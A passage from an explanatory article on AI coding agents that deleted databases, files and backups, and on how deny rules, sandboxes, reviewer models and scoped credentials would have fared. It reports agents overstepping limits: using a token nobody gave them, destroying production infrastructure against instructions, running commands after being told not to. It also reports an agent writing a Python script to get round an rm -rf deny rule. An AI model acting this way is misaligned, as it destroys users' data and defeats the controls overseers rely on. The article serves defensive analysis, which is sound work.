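Claude Code applies deny rules even in bypass mode, so a rule against `terraform destroy` would have stopped the command in its usual form. The agent might then have gone back to deleting items one at a time, which was slower but limited each mistake to one item. Grigorev told Rootly he had seen a Twitter post in which a rule blocked Codex from running `rm -rf`, and Codex wrote a Python script that did the same thing. This account is second-hand, but it fits what Anthropic says about the limits of its deny rules. At PocketOS, the agent sent its request with the general-purpose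 program `curl`, so a rule against Railway's own delete command would not have blocked it.

For deletions like the one in Antigravity, a built-in check is more dependable than a rule each user has to think of. Claude Code asks before `rm` or `rmdir` removes a critical path such as the home folder, and Anthropic says that neither an allow rule nor a hook can approve the deletion in advance.

Modes meant to restrict an agent can also fail. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent then ran more commands. A Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in how Plan Mode enforced its limits.

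A sandbox protects the user's own computer better than it protects a cloud account. Terraform had to contact Amazon to work, so a sandbox that let Grigorev's agent do its task would also have let it delete the database. A list of permitted addresses couldn't have blocked the deletion while allowing the agent's other Terraform requests, because they all went to Amazon's servers.

Claude Code and Cursor hadn't yet released their reviewer models when the agents deleted the two databases. At PocketOS, such a model would have had strong grounds to block the request, since the user hadn't asked for a deletion and the token came from an unrelated file. Grigorev's case would have been harder to judge, because the command `terraform destroy` is the same whether the state file lists duplicates or a live platform, and Claude Code's reviewer doesn't receive the contents of an archive. Its input would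 have included his instruction to leave production alone, which might have been enough for it to block the command. The Nx malware started its own sessions with confirmations off, so a reviewer model the developer had chosen for other sessions wouldn't have checked them.

Limiting what an agent's credentials can do would have prevented both database deletions, whatever the permission mode and however the agent worded its command. Grigorev similarly concluded that the agent should have had no access to the production database. He still keeps development and production in one Amazon account, because separate accounts would be too much work for one person. The PocketOS agent used a token that nobody had given it, so any token an agent can read on the computer is a risk, as well as the credentials a user gives it.

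Backups helped in all three deletions, but in both database cases the users had less protection than they thought. The deletions also erased their ordinary backups, and the users recovered their recent data only because Amazon and Railway held other copies. Grigorev now keeps backups outside Terraform's control, and an automated job restores the latest backup to a new database every night and runs a query to check that it works. Neither measure would help with a leaked password, which its owner has to replace.

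### Why these cases give no rate of harm

Nobody has published how many sessions passed without incident, so we can't calculate how often these incidents happen. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. That would be about one case per 53,000 sessions if there were 10 million sessions in total, or one per 5.3 million if there were a billion. Cyera sells data security products, so it has a commercial reason to draw attention to the damage.

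Comparing permission modes is harder still. Suppose a collection contains 20 reported deletions, 12 of them in bypass mode, and bypass mode accounts for 25% of all sessions, as it did in Claude Code in June 2026. Bypass sessions would have 4.5 times as many reported deletions per session as the others. But if people were three times as likely to report a deletion in bypass mode, perhaps because it makes a better story, the true ratio would be only 1.5. Bypass sessions may also run longer or involve different work. Anthropic's comparison does have a denominator, but it covers only the sessions its safety system flagged.

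The public cases are also not a typical sample. Grigorev's community has taught more than 100,000 people, and Crane invited reporters to contact him. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's support forum, johanstivenrengifo says they asked Railway's built-in agent to analyze a connection error and it deleted a disk holding about 400 MB of database backups. The post has no replies. Railway says its agent holds destructive changes for the user to review, so the user may have approved the deletion without realizing what it included, but the user doesn't say whether this happened.

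One widely covered incident is poorly sourced. In September 2026, TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of a developer's files, based on a Reddit post that its author had since deleted. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, which relies on TechRadar, says the agent was rebuilding a test environment and followed links from there into the live files, and that the project's Git history was also lost. Neither report says which permission mode the agent was using. If the story is accurate, a copy of the repository on another machine would have saved the history and any files already committed.

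Successful interventions seldom become public. A developer who notices that a command would delete the wrong database and rejects it at the prompt has lost nothing and has little to report. The same is true when a sandbox or a reviewer model stops the command, unless the company that makes the safeguard publishes the example. Collections of incidents therefore contain the failures of every safeguard but almost none of the successes.
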